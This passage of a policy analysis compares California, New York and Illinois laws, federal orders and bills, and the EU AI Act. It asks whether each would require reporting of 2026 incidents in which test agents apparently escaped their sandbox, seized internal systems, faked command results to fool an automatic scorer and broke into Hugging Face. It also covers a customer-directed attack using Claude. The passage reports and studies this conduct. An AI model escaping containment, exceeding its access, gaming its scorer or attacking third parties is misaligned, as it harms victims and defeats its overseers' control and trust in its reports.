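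*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, makes the more basic criticism that SB 53 sets no minimum for what a company must commit to in its framework. A company could publish a framework that commits it to almost nothing, or drop a commitment by publishing a new version. The company must publish its reasons within 30 days of a significant change, but nobody has to approve them. New York's wording is slightly stricter. It requires companies to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, while California requires them to describe only how they approach it.

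Illinois is the only one of the three states to require independent audits. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* identifies this as the main difference between SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, and the two earlier laws. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving the report.

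Auditors will check whether a company has followed its framework and published what the law requires, so they will be good at finding broken promises. If a framework promised to monitor every hacking test, for example, an auditor could discover that the company had left the monitors off, as OpenAI did in July. But auditors don't have to judge whether the framework is good enough, so ARI's criticism applies in Illinois too.

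### Who can speak up safely

California and Illinois forbid developers from punishing a "covered employee" who reports a serious danger or a violation of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share the reports with directors and officers at least quarterly.

The whistleblower protections in California's AI law cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That probably includes the security staff who responded to OpenAI's alert on 27 June, but perhaps not a researcher who happened to notice what the agents were doing. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed the group. Other employees can still use California's general whistleblower law to report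 violations, but it helps less when a company does something dangerous but legal.

### The four kinds of critical safety incident

A developer has to report an incident if it fits any of these descriptions:

1. Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or copies them without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk, as defined above, leads to actual harm.
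3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

The first three categories require somebody to be hurt, though very large property damage may be enough for the second. If a spy stole the weights of the world's most capable hacking model and nobody was injured, the developer would have no duty under these laws to report the theft. A California State Assembly analysis shows that, while SB 53 was going through the legislature, lawmakers deliberately narrowed some categories to incidents that cause actual harm.

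New York also started with a broader definition, which it later repealed. The text kept by the legal database Counsel Stack covered a frontier model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", as well as critical failures of technical controls. The definition still required the incident to provide evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, but it didn't require proof of deception.

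### Was the Hugging Face attack reportable?

Nobody was injured at Hugging Face, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the fourth description could apply. It applies only if all its requirements are met, and *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) goes through them one by one.

**Did the models deceive OpenAI?** Arnold and Llerena think they may have, because the agents got around OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen information. But the agents may only have used every means available, and when Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, it wasn't publicly known whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. METR later found faked command results, which strengthen the case for deception, but these were aimed mainly at the automatic scorer. It is debatable whether a scorer is one of the developer's "controls or monitoring".

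The law requires deception of the developer, and the sandbox escape doesn't settle whether that happened either. The escape relied on a software flaw, which an agent can exploit without deceiving anyone. Hugging Face reported that the attack included decoy activity, according to *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company* (Bailey, 2026). That might be deception, but its target was Hugging Face, not the developer.

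**Did it happen outside a test designed to produce this behaviour?** It probably did. The agents were taking a test, but ExploitGym was meant to measure hacking inside a sandbox. As far as Arnold and Llerena know, OpenAI didn't design the test to make its models deceive it or attack a real company. SB 53 excludes only tests designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour itself, so KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* overstates the exclusion when it reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

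**Did it show materially increased catastrophic risk?** Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest requirement to meet. The agents carried out an unsupervised cyberattack and evaded their developer's control, both of which appear in the definition of catastrophic risk. But the definition also requires a danger of mass casualties or enormous damage, and stealing code repositories falls far short of that. Someone could argue that agents able to gain administrator-level access to a technology company in 13 hours might do the same to a hospital network or power company. The law doesn't set a baseline for measuring the increase in risk, so it is hard to know how a court would decide.

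Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the attack didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Bailey concludes that it wouldn't have triggered a report in any of the three states. But in December the office of Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who leads the California Assembly's privacy committee, said it was still unclear whether any of the past year's incidents had met the threshold. That view is closer to Arnold and Llerena's reading, and it fits the law's wording better than a definite conclusion that no report was required.

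A company that isn't sure whether the definition applies has little reason to file a report. Arnold and Llerena object that the law requires the developer to establish deception and increased risk before reporting, when reports are meant to help the government discover such things.

The length of the reporting deadline could also have mattered if the earlier warnings had counted as an incident. OpenAI's staff traced an alert to the agents' message board on 27 June. If the deadline had run from that date, California's 15 days would have ended on 12 July, when the agents were already inside Hugging Face. A 72-hour deadline would have required a report by 30 June, 11 days before the break-in began. But it is even harder to argue that the message board alone showed a catastrophic risk.

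SB 53 might still apply if OpenAI's published framework promised precautions that the company didn't take during the test. The attorney general could then seek a penalty even if OpenAI had nothing to report.

### Attacks by customers

An attack like GTG-1002, which took place before SB 53 took effect, would be even less likely to require a report. Nobody stole Claude's weights, and no injuries were reported. The attackers deceived Claude by posing as security testers, but the law covers deception by a model against its developer. Claude was also following its users' instructions, so it is hard to say that anyone had lost control of it.

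If a customer used a frontier model to shut down a hospital's computers and ten patients died, the developer might have no duty to report the attack under these laws. The death toll would be too low for the second description, and the third would probably not apply if the model had done what the customer wanted.

A much deadlier attack might not count either if humans supervised it. The GTG-1002 operators approved the main steps of their attack. If a court treated this as "meaningful human oversight", the attack would fall outside the cyberattack part of the definition, even though the humans were criminals. Lawmakers presumably wanted to single out models that act on their own, but the wording could make an attack less likely to be reportable because a criminal supervised it.

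The laws don't require providers to monitor customers, close accounts or warn victims. A developer that promises these things in its framework has to do them, but only to the extent that it promised.

### Attacks with open-weight models

SB 53 treats publishing a model's weights as deployment, because it lets other people use, modify and copy the model. A developer of an open-weight frontier model must therefore publish basic information about it, and a large developer must add a summary of its risk assessments. But the 10²⁶ threshold is based on computing power, so the laws don't cover smaller models, even those that are good at hacking.

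The reporting rules are of little use once someone has downloaded the model, because the developer may never learn of an incident to report. The fourth description also makes little sense here, since the developer has no controls on the attacker's computer for the model to get around. All three states let members of the public, including victims, report critical safety incidents, but the incident would have to meet the same definition.

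New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. It might cover a Chinese developer whose model New Yorkers can download, but a $1 million penalty would be hard to collect from a company with no business in the state.

### Proposals for change

OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it in August. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. OpenAI would define these incidents as conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. That definition would cover the break-in at Hugging Face but not the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own research cluster, which was an equally important sign that OpenAI had lost control of the test.

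In December Bauer-Kahan introduced Assembly Bill 1. Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026) reports that the bill would lower the law's threshold for catastrophic risk to a single death or serious injury, require companies to disclose loss-of-control incidents, and let a state agency shut down models in an emergency. It would also apply the law to more companies. The legislature can take up the bill in January.

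Arnold and Llerena would base reporting on whether an incident gives the government new information about the risks. Reports would cover unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced hacking ability and security failures, even if nobody was harmed. The proposals would probably apply to the three situations as follows.

| Proposal | Hugging Face | Customer's attack like GTG-1002 | Attack with a downloaded model |
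|---|---|---|---|
| AB 1: threshold of one death or serious injury | Probably not, as nobody was hurt | No | Only if someone is hurt and the developer finds out |
| AB 1: reports of loss of control | Yes | Probably not, as the customer is in control | Probably not |
| OpenAI's wording for models in training or testing | Yes | No, as the model is already on sale | No |
| Arnold and Llerena's broader test | Yes | Probably | Only if the developer finds out |

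Lowering the casualty threshold would therefore do little about the incidents that prompted the debate. The loss-of-control requirement is much more useful for accidents during testing, and attacks by customers need a separate category.

Officials would also need more detail than they get now. SB 53's reporting form asks for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. Arnold and Llerena also want to know how difficult the sandbox was to escape, how long the company took to notice, and whether there had been similar incidents before. OpenAI voluntarily answered many of these questions in August. Arnold and Llerena recommend giving agencies the power to set reporting requirements and investigate serious cases, since nobody can predict every question.

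New York's new office can write rules to carry out the state's AI act and may consider further reporting requirements, including information about what happened after an incident. It is less clear that the office could use this power to change what counts as an incident. California's agency has no similar general power under SB 53.

A spokesperson for Governor Gavin Newsom told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated", but the law's annual review covers only the definitions of a frontier model and its developers. Changing the definition of a critical safety incident would require a new law. Newsom's administration has since sent the legislature dozens of recommendations, including minimum safety standards. In early December, Newsom was planning an executive order to prepare for bills that might follow.

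The states also differ in what they can share with federal agencies, which have more expertise in national security. California, Illinois and New York can all share incident reports. Large developers also send the states regular summaries of any assessments of the risks from models they use internally, and these summaries could contain early signs of trouble. New York can share them with other government bodies, but California and Illinois have no equivalent provision and limit access to officials who need to know.

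### The case for keeping the duties narrow

Companies worry that incident reports could reveal trade secrets or security flaws. A full account of the Hugging Face attack, for example, would have described a flaw in OpenAI's package service that other attackers might have been able to use. The existing laws address much of this concern by exempting incident reports from public-records requests. KQED points out that the public may therefore never learn about an incident that a company reports.

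The burden of reporting is a weaker objection while the form requires only a few lines. Finding the incidents takes far more work than filling in the form, as Anthropic's search of its old records showed. Detailed reports would be a greater burden, particularly if staff had to write them while still trying to stop an attack. Arnold and Llerena suggest a brief notice at first and a full report later, with routine incidents grouped into periodic reports.

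The best argument for caution about reporting requirements is that they might lead companies to test less. A developer that gives its agents difficult hacking exercises, or searches old records for escapes, will find more to report than one that does neither. If reports bring bad publicity or penalties, the more careful company will be worse off. Arnold and Llerena propose letting companies submit anonymous, combined reports and setting minimum testing requirements, so that a company couldn't avoid reporting by not testing.

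The current laws already have a version of this problem. Large developers must send the states a summary of "any" assessment they make of the risks from internal use, so a company that does fewer assessments has less to send. Each company's framework must explain how it assesses these risks, but the company decides how demanding the framework is. Minimum testing requirements would therefore be useful even if lawmakers didn't change the definition of an incident.

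## What federal AI rules exist or are proposed in the United States?

Congress has not passed a law requiring AI developers to test frontier models, report incidents or keep a way to shut models down. Federal policy is based on two executive orders and a voluntary accord, all from 2026. The orders bind government agencies but not companies, and the accord is not legally binding. Several bills would go further, and one of them would also override much of what California, New York and Illinois require.

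### The orders and the accord

President Trump signed the more substantial order, number 14409, on 2 June. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), requires agencies to design a voluntary scheme for testing models before release. They must also form a clearinghouse where officials, AI companies and infrastructure operators coordinate how they find software flaws and distribute patches. CISA must help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including advanced models where appropriate. The Attorney General must prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

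One clause prevents agencies from using the part of the order on testing as authority to require a licence or approval for new models. The clause doesn't limit their other powers, and ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's newest models.

On 29 September Trump signed the other order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). It makes "super intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI in official documents (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*).

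The accord of the same day deals with safety. Leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed it, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. They agreed that companies training and deploying frontier models should:

- monitor what the models can do, including in cybersecurity, and ensure that they don't hack or access systems in unintended ways;
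- have an internal team check that the monitoring works and that staff fix any problems;
- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the same controls;
- give an independent committee of the board the job of overseeing all this and receiving the reports.

The accord's wording on unintended hacking fits the attack on Hugging Face better than anything in the state laws. If OpenAI had followed the accord in July, its internal checkers should have noticed that nobody had switched on the reasoning monitors for its hacking tests. But the reports go to the company's own board, and the accord sets no penalty for companies that ignore it. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start".

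Self-policing also depends on executives listening to their staff. According to Basu, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An outside auditor might notice such a failure, but companies have an incentive to pick a lenient one. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), a commentary by a technology auditor, argues for rules on auditors, partly because careless firms can otherwise undercut careful ones.

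### Who tests models for the government

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST in the Commerce Department, is the closest American equivalent of Britain's AISI. It tests models by agreement with their developers. But Order 14409 gives the main role in judging models' hacking ability to the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence for the military and the government. The order doesn't name CAISI and only requires that NIST's director be consulted.

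The NSA, CISA and the Treasury are to develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities and set a threshold. The NSA's director then decides which models are above the threshold and so count as "covered frontier models". A developer can voluntarily ask whether a model qualifies, give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and help choose those partners.

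The NSA has deep experience of breaking into networks, so it is well placed to judge whether a model would help with that. The drawback is that the tests and the threshold are secret, so outsiders can't check them, although officials may share results with developers. The White House discussed the framework with AI companies in early August but had not published it by 10 September, when LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* described a lawsuit to obtain it. More than two dozen advocates on the left and right had also asked for its release.

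An earlier version of the order allowed 90 days for the government's preview. Trump rejected that version hours before he was due to sign it, according to Breaking Defense (2026), and said he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

Even 90 days would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the countdown starts from a planned release and OpenAI didn't plan to release the research model that most of the agents ran on. Theo Bearman of IAPS, a think tank, recommended in June that the NSA explicitly consider internal models too. The scheme could help more with attacks by customers, since an early warning about a model's abilities gives its developer time to strengthen the safeguards. It offers little against the open-weight models popular with ARTEX's users, because those models' Chinese developers are unlikely to give an unreleased model to an American intelligence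 agency.

### The main bills

Four bills show the range of mechanisms that Congress could choose from.

| Bill | What triggers action | Who decides | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Reporting Act | A dangerous ability, security breach or safety incident | Commerce Department | Report within seven days |
| AI Kill Switch Act | An incident such as loss of control, outside testing | Homeland Security, through CISA | Keep the means to shut a model down, report within 15 days, obey emergency orders |
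| FRONTIER Act | A critical safety incident or an imminent catastrophic risk | Commerce Department | Publish a safety framework, undergo audits, report incidents, obey emergency orders |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Plans to release an advanced model | Energy Department | Take part in government testing |

None of these bills has become law. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that hasn't passed by then lapses, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

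Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act on 25 June, before the attack on Hugging Face. According to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026), the Commerce Department would choose which models to cover and consult developers and other experts on the reporting thresholds. The department would have to pass the most serious reports to congressional leaders within 48 hours.

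This flexibility would let officials avoid the narrow definitions in the state laws. If Commerce had counted OpenAI's message-board alert of 27 June as an incident, the company would have had to report it by 4 July, a week before the break-in. The report would have helped only if someone had recognised the danger and pressed OpenAI to stop. Commerce could also include attacks by customers, such as GTG-1002. Attacks with downloaded models would mostly go unreported, as under the state laws.

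### The AI Kill Switch Act

Moran also sponsors the AI Kill Switch Act with Ted Lieu, a California Democrat. They introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted its role at Hugging Face. It would apply to companies that offer a model as a service and earn at least $500 million a year from it, if the computing power used to develop the model would cost more than $100 million.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, lists four kinds of incident. In the first two, a model sabotages an order to shut it down, or hides its abilities or actions from a monitor. In the third, it does something its developer or operator didn't intend that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in economic damage. In the fourth, which the bill calls loss of control, it pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend.

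If the Secretary of Homeland Security determined that such an incident had occurred, the department could order the company to suspend an account, cut off users or shut the model down. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and activity records and tell affected users where practicable. It could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime. It could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court. Ignoring an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

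The bill probably wouldn't cover the Hugging Face attack, because it counts only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its faults, and the bill requires this to happen in a controlled environment. OpenAI's agents had left theirs, so a court might decide that the red-teaming exception no longer applied. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and a set of 898 exercises sounds like an example. The state laws have a much narrower exception, which covers only tests designed to produce the deceptive behaviour itself. The copy of the bill on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, which may explain the gap. CISA could update the definitions of covered companies and models, but not of an incident.

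The shutdown requirement would also have added little before the attack, because OpenAI could already stop its tests. A rehearsed procedure would have been more useful on 19 July, when staff took hours to begin stopping agents that were attacking OpenAI's own systems.

For attacks by customers, the bill's most useful requirement would be a modest one, that companies be able to suspend any account or pattern of use that they or the government identify as likely to break the law. Anthropic could already do this when it caught GTG-1002, but the rule would hold less careful companies to the same standard. It is less clear whether such an attack would justify an emergency order, because the bill doesn't define "operator". Anthropic didn't intend Claude to spy on anyone, but the people directing it did.

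The bill's casualty threshold is much lower than the states', so a customer's attack that killed ten hospital patients could count if it is enough that the developer did not intend the attack.

A shutdown can also do harm. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 in June, security teams lost access along with everyone else. The bill would require CISA to consider milder measures when writing its rules, such as slowing a model, disabling one ability or moving users to an earlier version. It would also require the government to explain each order to Congress, a protection Anthropic did not have under the secret directive in June.

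### Why a shutdown order needs a hosted model

An agent needs output from its model before each new step, so it stalls if the provider of a hosted model cuts off access. Malicious software the agent has already installed may keep running, and the attacker can try to connect the harness to another company's model, as ARTEX allows. Even so, cutting off access interrupts the attack and gives the victim time to respond.

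A downloaded model runs on the attacker's own hardware. A government could order the developer to remove its download page and close its hosted service, but neither step would affect existing copies. The attacker could also remove a built-in off switch, because they control the software that runs the model.

Rep. Ted Lieu acknowledged in an interview that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models, though he didn't rule out adding them to an alert system later (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026).

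An order could still affect an open-weight model that someone else offers as a service. As worded, the bill might apply to a large American cloud host that earned enough from selling access to one. Attackers using that host would lose access, but those running the model on their own machines would not. The hacker in Zhuhai used DeepSeek's own service, which the company could technically have shut down, but an American order to do so would be hard to enforce in China.

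### The FRONTIER Act

Also on 23 July, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the most comprehensive of the four bills. It uses the same computing threshold as the state laws and places more duties on larger companies. Companies with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to publish a safety framework, follow it and pass an annual audit.

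The FRONTIER Act would also require companies with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending to have a licensed "independent verification organisation" judge whether their precautions are good enough. The ordinary audit checks only whether a company complies with its chosen framework, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. Critics found the same weakness in California's law, and the Act would remove it for the largest developers. The Act would also let the Commerce Department set minimum requirements for every framework.

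The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes reportable incidents more broadly than the state laws do. Its list includes theft of a model's weights and loss of control, and does not mention death or injury. If the full definition is equally broad, OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face attack. Large developers would also have to report catastrophic risks from models they use only internally.

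The Commerce Department could suspend a model's development, release or internal use only if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, a danger about as large as those the state laws cover. The first order could last 45 days, and a final order could last 90 days unless the department made a new finding. The Hugging Face attack and GTG-1002 probably would not have qualified. An order could stop a developer from publishing an open-weight model if officials found such a risk before its release.

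Americans for Responsible Innovation doubts that private verifiers can do the job yet. It argues that no independent market for this work exists, so the government should do the checking first and hand it over gradually. The bill's sponsors seem aware of the problem, since the bill would have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, report every year on whether the verifiers are independent of the AI industry.

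### Compulsory testing and the talks in the Senate

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The bill would create a testing programme in the Energy Department and forbid developers of the most powerful models from releasing them without taking part.

A year later the senators used the attacks by AI agents to press for a vote. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough", they wrote in a letter quoted by Solender (2026) in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. But a condition on release, like the NSA's scheme, doesn't prevent an accident with a model that the developer hasn't released. It would be more useful for open-weight models from American developers, since it would apply before publication.

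In November, Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy published an outline for a SAFE AI Act. According to Johnson (2026), in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*, developers would have to publish and enforce safety frameworks and disclose how they use AI for autonomous research and development, with civil penalties for violations. The outline also calls for channels for companies to work with the government and outside researchers on safety. These duties would apply at all times, not only after an incident. They could have made a difference at Hugging Face if OpenAI's framework had required monitoring of every hacking test, and in an attack by a customer if the framework had covered account monitoring. They would not affect an attacker using a downloaded model.

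Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were also negotiating a bipartisan safety bill in September. LaCasse reported that people close to the talks told Semafor the bill was the only realistic chance of passing AI safety legislation before the November elections, and that the senators might introduce it within a week. No such law passed before the elections. Public accounts of the talks mention "commonsense guardrails" but not what would trigger them or who would decide, so it is not yet clear whether the bill would have affected any of these attacks.

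OpenAI was lobbying Congress for mandatory national requirements at the time, but Republican leaders were reluctant. House Speaker Mike Johnson warned against overly burdensome rules, and Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a hoax.

### The hearing on 2 December

The House Oversight Committee heard both sides of the argument in early December. Maxwell Frost, a Florida Democrat, said companies that build models capable of such breaches must also secure the systems they run. Morgan Plummer of Americans for Responsible Innovation asked for mandatory testing of AI models for dangerous cyber abilities before release, reporting of serious incidents to federal regulators, and access for independent evaluators.

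Republicans and industry groups said that regulators should first use existing laws. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, asked where statutes on fraud, theft and hacking fall short. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit, suggested that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could act against deceptive claims about AI products. He said the incidents resulted from decisions by the people who designed the sandboxes, issued the credentials and supervised the runs, and that the law could require those people to take reasonable care.

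The September accord may have made existing law more useful. If a company publicly promised to have outsiders audit its controls and then didn't, the FTC might treat the promise as deceptive. Congress can also investigate without a new statute. In September, Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about the Hugging Face attack, ahead of a Senate subcommittee investigation.

But these legal tools mostly apply after the harm is done. The main federal hacking law also requires intent, which is hard to show when nobody told an agent to break in. Chilson's account of the causes even supports some of what Plummer wants, because if people's decisions led to the attack, rules on how they run tests could have prevented it.

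Burlison also objected that Congress might take two or three years to write a rule, by which time the technology would look completely different. California's experience partly supports him, since SB 53 had been in force for just over six months when the Hugging Face attack exposed the gaps in its definitions. Rather than wait, Congress would do better to set the basic duty and let an agency update the details, as Moran's reporting bill would. The Kill Switch Act would give CISA 90 days to write its first rules and require it to update them every year.

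A law that required more hacking tests could lead to more break-ins if it didn't also set standards for isolating and monitoring the tests. The Hugging Face attack and several similar incidents began as hacking tests.

### Overriding the state laws

Trump began trying to limit state AI regulation before these attacks. In December 2025 he signed *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, because that takes a court ruling or an act of Congress.

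Obernolte and Trahan's discussion draft of 4 June, the Great American AI Act, would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. According to LawAI, Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would support an override before Trahan agreed. Trahan said the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos had motivated her. Mollenkamp reported in CQ-Roll Call that the proposed override had already brought her significant criticism.

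The FRONTIER Act, which is based on that draft, has a narrower override. States could not impose new duties on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risks, independent audits or incident reports. The sponsors cite SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of such laws. States could still regulate the businesses and people who use AI, protect children and enforce their general laws. Trahan's office gives no end date for the override in its summary.

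A single national rule has advantages for incidents like these. A developer would send its report to one federal department instead of three state offices with different deadlines, and that department could more easily involve the NSA or CISA. State attorneys general could still choose to receive the reports and sue for penalties. Companies would also face heavier fines, up to $1 million per violation per day.

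A drawback of the override is that states could no longer fix their own laws. It would probably block California's Assembly Bill 1, which would require companies to disclose loss-of-control incidents. It might also affect two California laws that Newsom signed in September, which provide for independent assessments of frontier models and a register of AI auditors. Americans for Responsible Innovation would accept only a narrow override with conditions.

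The value of the exchange depends on how easily federal officials could correct mistakes in the new law. The FRONTIER Act would let them set minimum standards for safety frameworks and exempt more companies by raising the size thresholds. Trahan's summary mentions no power to widen the definition of a reportable incident. Without that power, developers would have no duty to report other kinds of attack that fell outside the definition until Congress changed the law, and states could not require those reports in the meantime.

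## What do the EU's AI and cybersecurity laws cover?

The European Union already has the kind of binding law that Congress is still debating. Since August 2025, its *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) has required developers of the most capable models to reduce the risk of large-scale harm. The European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce those duties on 2 August 2026, about three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. Separate EU cybersecurity laws place duties on software makers and on the organisations that hackers attack.

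### Which models the AI Act covers

The strictest rules apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which includes serious harm to public safety or security that could spread widely. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the US state laws. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks but can argue that its model is an exception.

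The computing power used to train a model is only a rough guide to its hacking ability. A common estimate of that computing power multiplies six by the number of parameters the model uses at each step (its active parameters) and by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in its training data. A model with 40 billion active parameters and 20 trillion training tokens would need 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations, about half the threshold, and might still be good at breaking into networks. The Commission can itself add such a model to the group, including after a warning from its Scientific Panel. According to the European Commission, the panel has 60 independent experts.

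### What developers have to do

The main duties are in the Act's Article 55, *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*. Developers must:

- evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing;
- assess and reduce systemic risks from its development, release and use;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them "without undue delay";
- protect the model and the computers it runs on against theft and tampering.

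A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives the details. Every signatory has to examine four risks: "cyber offence", loss of control, large-scale manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Cyber offence covers models that let less skilled people carry out sophisticated attacks, or that make attacks more damaging by automating steps such as finding flaws and writing exploits.

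Before releasing a model, a company that has signed the code decides how much risk is acceptable, tests the model against that standard and sends the results to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. If the risk is too high, the company has to add safeguards or hold the model back. The code lists staged access as an example of a safeguard, so a programme like Project Glasswing could qualify. As in California, the company sets its own standard, but the AI Office can challenge the result.

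Signatories normally have to bring in outside evaluators too. Most leading evaluators are based outside the EU, according to the European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in which the Commission promises support for a European evaluation centre in 2027. Companies that don't sign the code must find another way to show that they comply. Signing doesn't guarantee that the Commission will consider a company compliant.

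### When an incident counts as serious

The Act's definition of a serious incident, quoted by DLA Piper (2025), covers an "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that leads directly or indirectly to any of these:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

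Under the EU rules, a single death is enough harm, whereas the US state laws generally require more than 50 deaths or serious injuries for a cyberattack. An attack can also count even if a human oversaw it. If a customer used a model to shut down a hospital's computers and ten patients died, the harm would be serious enough. But the developer could still argue that its system hadn't malfunctioned, because it did what the customer wanted.

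The code sets deadlines for a first report, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved. The company has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. OpenAI has signed the whole code, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

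If OpenAI had treated its agents' takeover of the internal package service on 5 July as a serious breach, its report would have been due under the five-day deadline by 10 July, the day before the break-in at Hugging Face began. The AI Office would have had very little time to act, and its enforcement powers had not yet taken effect.

### What the AI Office can do

The Commission can now demand information, request access to a model to test it, and require a developer to reduce risks. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or order its withdrawal. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in the US states.

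Fortune (2026) reported in July that the AI Office was adding 38 people to help enforce the rules by monitoring companies including OpenAI and DeepSeek. The office also has a confidential channel for whistleblowers.

The EU amended the Act in July but didn't change Article 55. The amendment, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), puts the AI Office in charge of most AI systems whose maker also developed the underlying model. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex fit that description. For these systems, the office can inspect business premises in the EU, question staff and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover.

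These additional powers will have little effect on hacking agents for now. Most of the Act's duties for AI systems, as opposed to models, apply only to "high-risk" uses such as recruitment or the safety of critical infrastructure. The same amendment postponed those duties until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

### The first investigations

The Commission was talking to OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' attacks before its powers took effect, according to Reuters (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). In September, the Commission confirmed that it had sent some developers its first formal requests for information, but didn't name them.

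Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) then reported that the EU was investigating both companies. According to Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026), they had voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office found insufficient. The formal requests covered security, outside evaluation, how developers monitor the use of their models, and whether models run in environments they can't break out of. These reports don't describe a finding that either company broke the law. The Scientific Panel held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which developers lost control of models.

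OpenAI's reporting has been uneven. The Commission has confirmed that OpenAI filed an incident report about its agents' takeover of the German wiki, where they wrote about 18,000 posts in two months. The Commission wouldn't say when the report was filed, so outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI sent it "without undue delay". Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* stated that the company had filed no formal report about the "RubyGems" incident, although the AI Office knew about it. Euractiv noted that the law isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report.

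### Does the Act cover accidents during testing?

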